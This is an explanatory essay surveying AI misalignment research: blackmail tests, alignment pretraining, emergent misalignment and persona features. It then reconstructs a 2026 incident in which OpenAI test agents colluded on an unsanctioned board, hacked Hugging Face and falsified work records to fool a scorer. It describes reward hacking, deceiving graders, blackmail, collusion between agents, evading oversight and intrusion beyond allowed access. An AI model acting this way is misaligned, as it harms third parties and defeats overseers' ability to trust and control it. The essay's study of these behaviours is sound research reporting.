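A very different set of examples worked as well with about a twenty-eighth as much text. In these, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI, which has no tools and isn't itself under threat, gives advice. By far the most important step in preparing the examples was having Claude rewrite each answer to match the relevant part of the constitution. When the researchers left this step out, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent.

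This result is oddly reassuring for the sceptics, because it makes the danger look more human than Omohundro supposed, and perhaps easier to treat. If Claude simply calculated means to ends, training it to advise a user about someone else's dilemma should hardly affect whether it blackmails Kyle. The training works as though it changes a character, who then behaves differently in other situations.

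Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same research, adds that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. But good results on the test may not carry over to other situations. Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained directly on similar scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Opus 4.5 and later models. Models pretrained after the experiments became public may also have been trained on descriptions of them, which could have affected their scores. Anthropic says its checks can't rule out that a model would take catastrophic action in some other situation. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer models from several developers still misbehaved in other simulated workplaces.

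### Changing what a model reads about AI

To test whether writing about AI makes models misbehave, researchers have to vary that writing in the pretraining data and keep the rest of the pretraining as similar as possible. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four versions of a fairly small language model.

The first version learned from ordinary web text. The researchers removed most discussion of AI from the second version's text, along with texts about menacing non-human minds such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The third version learned from the ordinary text plus invented documents about AIs that behave badly. These documents made up about 1 per cent of the total. The fourth had the same amount of extra text about AIs that behave well.

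The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with a choice of two actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The harmful action always offered some general advantage, such as survival or resources. The researchers had written their extra documents to match about two-thirds of the scenarios, and they used the rest to test whether the effect would extend to scenarios the documents didn't cover.

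| Writing about AI in the training text | Harmful choices, matched scenarios | Harmful choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about bad AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about good AIs | 9% | 6% |

The second row is the best evidence that existing writing about AI contributes to harmful choices. However, the filter removed news and technical papers as well as fiction, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from science fiction. Some of the removed text was probably written by people warning about AI takeover. The filtered model still chose the harmful action fairly often, so writing about AI is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

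The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker than the evidence that good examples help. Adding documents about bad AIs raised the rate of harmful actions by only six points in the matched scenarios and not at all in the others. Choosing at random would lead to the harmful action half the time, so rates of 45 or 51 per cent don't by themselves show an inclination to misbehave. The rates of 9 and 6 per cent are far below chance. The researchers were also able to train each version only once, which makes the smaller differences less certain.

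All four versions then went through the same post-training. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful action 34 per cent of the time, and the one trained on extra examples of good AIs did so 9 per cent of the time. Surprisingly, the model trained on more text about bad AIs now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned to represent bad behaviour clearly may be easier to train out of it. But when they added the bad examples only late in pretraining, some of the harm survived post-training.

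These results suggest that deleting *Frankenstein* and *R.U.R.* from the training text would do less to make AI safe than adding examples of machines that face the same temptations and resist them. But the models were too weak to test as agents, so they chose between two written options, which is much easier than turning down a real opportunity.

### From insecure code to world domination

A model can also start behaving like a villain after training that doesn't mention AI or villains. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a small set of examples in which a user asks for help with a programming task and the assistant supplies code with a security hole. The model then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and said that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

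Their control experiments show that insecure code alone isn't enough to produce the effect. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that it did not appear when they trained models on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. Slipping a security hole into a stranger's program is careless or malicious, even though writing the same hole for a class on security is helpful.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, measured the effect in four openly available models. They trained the models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, asked them general questions, and had another language model grade the answers. Depending on the model and the kind of advice, 17 to 35 per cent of the answers were misaligned, compared with less than half a per cent for versions trained on good advice.

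In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They first reproduced the effect with bad advice on several subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

They then used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's internal activity into about 2.1 million simpler patterns, called features. They picked out the thousand whose activity had increased most after the bad training and tested each by strengthening it in the original model. Of the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment, the strongest was one they called the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the badly trained versions behave better. This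 is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the feature directly and the model's behaviour changed as a result.

The toxic persona feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Training on bad advice about cars therefore seems to strengthen a type of character that the model had already learned. That would explain why the change spreads to subjects far from cars, and perhaps also why it is easy to reverse. For a model trained on insecure code, 200 good examples were enough to remove the misalignment.

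Vetter and colleagues looked for the origins of such features in a million web documents from a public collection, because the models' pretraining text is secret. The documents that most strongly activated the features were often about villains, domination and harmful agency. Most of the features that caused misalignment involved the pursuit of power or control. A Gemma model wrote "One world, one people, all worshipping me" when the researchers strengthened one of these features.

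LeCun and Zador expected machines to have no drive to dominate. A small internal change does make the Gemma model produce text that sounds like a dictator's, though the model has not tried to dominate anyone.

Vetter and colleagues also found that training models on the human-written documents about villains did not reliably make them misaligned, but training them on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. A model may learn a villain's character from documents without adopting it in its role as assistant. Whether it adopts the character seems to depend on the form of the examples, or perhaps on something about the way language models write. Tice and colleagues' invented documents also came from language models, so their results can't show whether ordinary human fiction has the same effect.

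### What sort of character would write this?

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) combine such findings into a general account in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that a model learns many characters in pretraining, and that post-training selects one and refines it into the Assistant, the character that answers users. Each training example acts as evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

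To see how this would work with made-up numbers, suppose that a model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the Assistant is a careful helper rather than a saboteur. The helper leaves a security hole in one program in a hundred and the saboteur in one in two, so the saboteur is fifty times as likely to leave one. After one program with a hole, the probability that the Assistant is a saboteur rises from 1 to about 34 per cent, and after two it is about 96 per cent. If the user had asked for the hole, both characters would have written it, so the example would leave the odds at 99 to 1.

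Training doesn't literally perform this calculation, and a real model can produce more characters, including an incompetent programmer and a sarcastic one. But the account explains why the same code has such different effects in different contexts. Marks and colleagues compare it to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

Marks and colleagues give another example, in which someone asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other AI assistants and began its private reasoning for it with a line about not revealing its secret goal. The model completed the line with "making paperclips". They find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training rewarded an interest in paperclips. The model had probably learned from writing about AI that a machine with a secret goal makes paperclips. So a model's statement that it wants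 to make paperclips can't count as independent support for Bostrom's argument, because the model may be repeating his example.

Marks and colleagues recommend reasoning about the Assistant much as we reason about people. They think we can predict its behaviour by asking what a character with its traits would do, though they don't claim that the underlying model is a person or that the Assistant has feelings. They expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as "ambition, megalomania, paranoia, or resentment". They warn that a model that portrays the Assistant as mistreated by people might also portray it as taking revenge on its developer.

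These are almost exactly the traits that sceptics accuse worried people of reading into machines, but in this case there is some evidence for them. Researchers can find a feature that responds to villains in human text, and when they strengthen it, the assistant becomes villainous. This doesn't vindicate the older stories, whose writers assumed that a machine would become resentful without explaining how.

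Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour personas explain. The underlying model may have aims of its own and play the Assistant only when that is useful, an idea researchers often draw as a monster wearing a friendly mask. Or it may be like an operating system, which runs the Assistant without wanting anything. They also point out that features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones. If so, researchers would tend to find the evidence that supports personas and miss other evidence.

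### Strange characters or relentless optimisers

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei uses personas to argue against the classic case for takeover, in which a machine seeks power as a means to its final goal. He says that models inherit a vast range of humanlike motives from pretraining and that post-training is thought to select among them, so a model's behaviour needn't come from a single goal. He still takes the danger seriously, but he is more concerned about strange, humanlike personas than about a machine that pursues only one goal.

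If he is right, developers need to worry about sudden changes of character as well as badly chosen goals. A model might behave well for months and then meet a situation that brings out a different persona. The blackmail results partly support him, because changing the AI's name or training it on stories affected its behavior. But they don't rule out the classic case. Before further training, Claude often reasoned that its shutdown would prevent it from serving American interests, which is the step from ends to means that Omohundro described. It may have learned to reason this way from human text, but the reasoning can be effective whatever its origin.

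People who expect stronger optimisation to override personas can also reply that pretraining only determines where a model starts. Reinforcement learning keeps changing the model, and developers are using more of it on long tasks. Suppose an honest persona cheats on one task in a thousand, and each round of training multiplies the odds of cheating by 1.1 because cheating earns slightly more reward. After a hundred rounds, the model cheats about 93 per cent of the time, so the persona has only delayed frequent cheating. This wouldn't happen if the model never cheated, because training can't strengthen an action that never occurs, as Turner pointed out about optimal policies.

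The evidence so far is divided. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for bad answers. The reward was a single number, with no story or description of a villain, but the model became broadly misaligned and sometimes described itself in its written reasoning as having a "bad boy" persona. Here, optimisation brought out a persona instead of replacing it. However, they found no broad misalignment in models that had learned to exploit flaws in real coding tasks, though these models did show more deception and more sabotage of oversight. That looks more like useful habits than a change of character, although a persona could be involved there too.

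Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents and stories survived reinforcement learning. But they ran that training on tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour, so the reward and the persona encouraged the same conduct. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

A harder test would set the persona against optimisation. Researchers could take two copies of a model, give only one the stories and ethical advice, and then train both on long tasks in which breaking a rule earned more reward. If both copies then broke the rule equally often, including in new situations, optimisation would have overridden the persona. If the first copy kept refusing to break the rule, even though it continued to earn less reward, Amodei's emphasis on character would have much better support.

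## The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. This attack had a real victim and nobody planned it, whereas in the blackmail experiments researchers had written a plot that steered the model towards the crime. The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, so investigators could look for their motives.

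Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices reconstructing the attack for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Their report came out in August, on the same day as OpenAI's own technical report.

### An exam with impossible questions

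The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent received a program with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data proving it had succeeded. The instructions prohibited getting the flag any other way. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

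Many of the tasks were impossible because the known weakness offered no way to reach the flag. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its own task was impossible left a message where other agents could find it, asking for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the right flags without doing the tasks. But they had concluded from the paper describing ExploitGym that a scorer would examine the record of their work and fail any agent that had taken a forbidden route. They set out to deceive this scorer, and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how it worked. On 11 July, agents joined the attack on the company in large numbers, and about 700 eventually took part. They gained administrator-level access to some of its systems and downloaded four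 private collections of code before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

The agents broke into Hugging Face to find out how the scorer would examine the record of their work. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI was not using a scorer that did this, so the agents could have passed by handing in the flags they already had.

### Why they joined

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand the scorer, and less to steal answers. The researchers had other AI agents read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label every reason they found, and most of the 100 had several.

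| Reason for joining the attack | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or records. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. The two aims are hard to separate, since a record of an earlier attempt might also reveal how the scorer had judged it. But many agents were already confident that their tasks had no proper solution, which supports Wijk and colleagues' view.

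In July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". The agents' reasoning published a month later contradicts this. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's systems. Wijk and colleagues found no agent in the sample they checked that had decided the attack was an intended part of its task.

### How far to trust the reasoning

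There are some grounds for trusting the agents' written reasoning, although a model's written reasoning may not be what produces its behaviour. The agents put a lot of effort into falsifying the record of their actions, but a search of about 1,300 transcripts found no sign that they tried to disguise their reasoning, and they discussed their cheating openly. OpenAI also says it tries to avoid training on such reasoning, so the agents had less opportunity to learn to make it look innocent. Their actions also fit what they wrote, since they used their access to look for private test data and records of earlier attempts.

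The analysis of the reasoning is less reliable. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, too much for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. They noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. They did not have time to check the labels in the table carefully. A few wrong labels would hardly matter when 97 out of 100 agents share a reason, but the model might have missed hostility if it consistently interpreted the agents' reasoning charitably.

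### Resentment, rank and freedom

Journalists and researchers described the same events in different words. In August, Fortune wrote of a "rogue AI incident" and a "secret messaging board". Wijk and colleagues call the board "unsanctioned" and put "swarm" in quotation marks, although one agent reacted to the board by writing "Wow huge distributed agent swarm". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

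"Rogue" suggests that the agents had abandoned their assignment for a cause of their own, but nearly all of them were still trying to pass the test. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) calls the attack "accidental" in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, but that word suits OpenAI better than the agents, which knew they were out of bounds. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, prefers "genie behavior". That captures their single-mindedness, but a genie in a story usually keeps to the letter of a wish, and these agents broke their written instructions. "Unsanctioned" is less vivid, but it assumes nothing about motive.

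None of the reasons in the table is resentment, love of rank or a wish for freedom. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Wijk and colleagues ran twelve searches on the full set of transcripts and none was specifically for those motives. When Hugging Face shut the agents out, those in the published excerpts noted that their access had failed, and then waited or told the others, whereas a resentful person might have hit back.

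The agent that looked most like a status-seeker sent about a tenth of all the work assignments on the board while it was active. It gained that position partly because the agent that had started the board, which was working on the same task with a much smaller remaining budget, handed over its research. Omohundro's chess robot would likewise step aside for a copy that could do the job. The agents also sometimes deferred to one another. One asked on the board whether it could email a researcher to request a dataset, and dropped the idea when another objected that this would be manipulative.

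A survival drive fits the evidence even less well. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their chance of passing but would give the other agents information. Many of the volunteers thought they had little to lose, because they had already seen a flag by a forbidden route and expected to fail. One wrote "Our own utility maybe already near zero" and "Sacrifice rational."

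Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that an agent has a 2 per cent chance of passing, and that an experiment that ends its run would raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. By volunteering, it would give up 0.02 expected passes of its own and add 3 among the others. It would do so if it counted everybody's score, but not if it counted only its own. Some agents did volunteer, so a wish to pass their own tests can't be the whole explanation.

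In other respects the agents seemed very human. They congratulated one another and apologised for mistakes. One reacted to finding the board with "OH MY GOD!" Another, having second thoughts about a promise to risk its run, did what it called an "emotional check". It noted that its "gut" was against the experiment, but decided that it was only fair to keep its word. Sceptics rarely mention group loyalty among the human traits that people read into machines, but here it made the agents more dangerous. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached results that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

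Unlike the chess robot, the agents also had something like a conscience, but it rarely stopped them. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At most six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

### Training, imitation or a bad test

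OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour mainly to training. It had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. When it reviewed the training, it found that some agents had earned reward by cheating. One was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original and copied it. Cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the research model. In one of those runs, agents also probed systems outside their task more often, and serious cases of unauthorised communication rose sharply.

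This is specification gaming, as with the boat that circled for points, but on a much larger scale. Unlike the boat, which could not represent its score, these agents reasoned at length about what the scorer would check. Training seems to have given them something close to a goal of passing tests, although Turner argued that training need not make an agent want reward. The agents' willingness to help one another may also have come from training. OpenAI believes that they learned to collaborate through an official tool, where doing so earned reward, and then kept collaborating where nobody had authorised it.

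If this account is right, optimisation for a score led hundreds of agents to cause coordinated harm without anger or ambition. But the evidence consists of trends found afterwards, and the models were presumably becoming more capable at the same time. OpenAI was also investigating itself, although it had little to gain from finding that its training had rewarded cheating.

The agents may instead have been imitating people. Their pretraining text very probably included hackers' discussions and engineering teams' messages, and a model that has learned such personas might produce the vetoes, the deadlines and the talk of sacrifice without being rewarded for them. Imitation is a good explanation for the style of the messages, but a weaker one for why the misconduct increased during reinforcement learning, unless reward strengthened a habit the model had first learned from text. That combination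 seems more likely to me than either explanation alone.

A sceptic about takeover can reply that OpenAI simply built a bad test. It gave agents impossible tasks, let some work for days, and switched off safeguards that its customers' models have. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. In early experiments after the incident, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products cut the tendency to break into outside systems by more than 99 per cent.

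These figures show that the test's design mattered a great deal, but a faulty test explains what triggered the agents' behaviour better than it explains why they responded as they did. GPT-5.5 also met a blocked route in the office experiments, but it reported the problem and stopped. The behaviour had also appeared earlier, outside hacking tests. In May, an agent in training could not open the files it needed for a spreadsheet task and tried to break through to the internet. People in real offices also set impossible tasks, usually by accident.

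Similar behaviour has appeared elsewhere. In a cyber evaluation in late July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. None of the attempts succeeded, according to the technical paper that Willison quotes.

On Planned Obsolescence, one of the Hugging Face investigators calls the incident "a major warning shot". It supports part of the case for takeover. The agents sought access and credentials as a means to an end, as instrumental convergence predicts, and OpenAI did not connect them with the attack until a week after it was over. But their end was to pass a test, and none of the published reasoning concerns control over people or any goal that would outlast the test. Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done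 worse things in other circumstances, or the days after 13 July, when agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems.

The agreement also didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct. Researchers could put saved versions of the research model, from before and after reinforcement learning, through the same test in a properly sealed copy of the environment. They would have to count attempts as well as successes, because the earlier versions would be less skilled. If the earliest versions already organised themselves and tried to attack outsiders, imitation would be the better explanation. If the attempts appeared only after training had rewarded cheating, and disappeared when researchers repeated the training without those rewards, OpenAI's account would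 be much stronger.

To find out how far the test itself caused the attacks, researchers could replace the impossible tasks with very hard ones and give full credit to an agent that correctly reported a task as impossible. If the attacks stopped, the sceptic would be largely right about this incident. If agents still broke into other people's systems when an honest answer would have earned the same score, the cause would be what they had learned. For now, nobody can run these experiments on the model that led the attack, because OpenAI has encrypted it and removed its own researchers' access.
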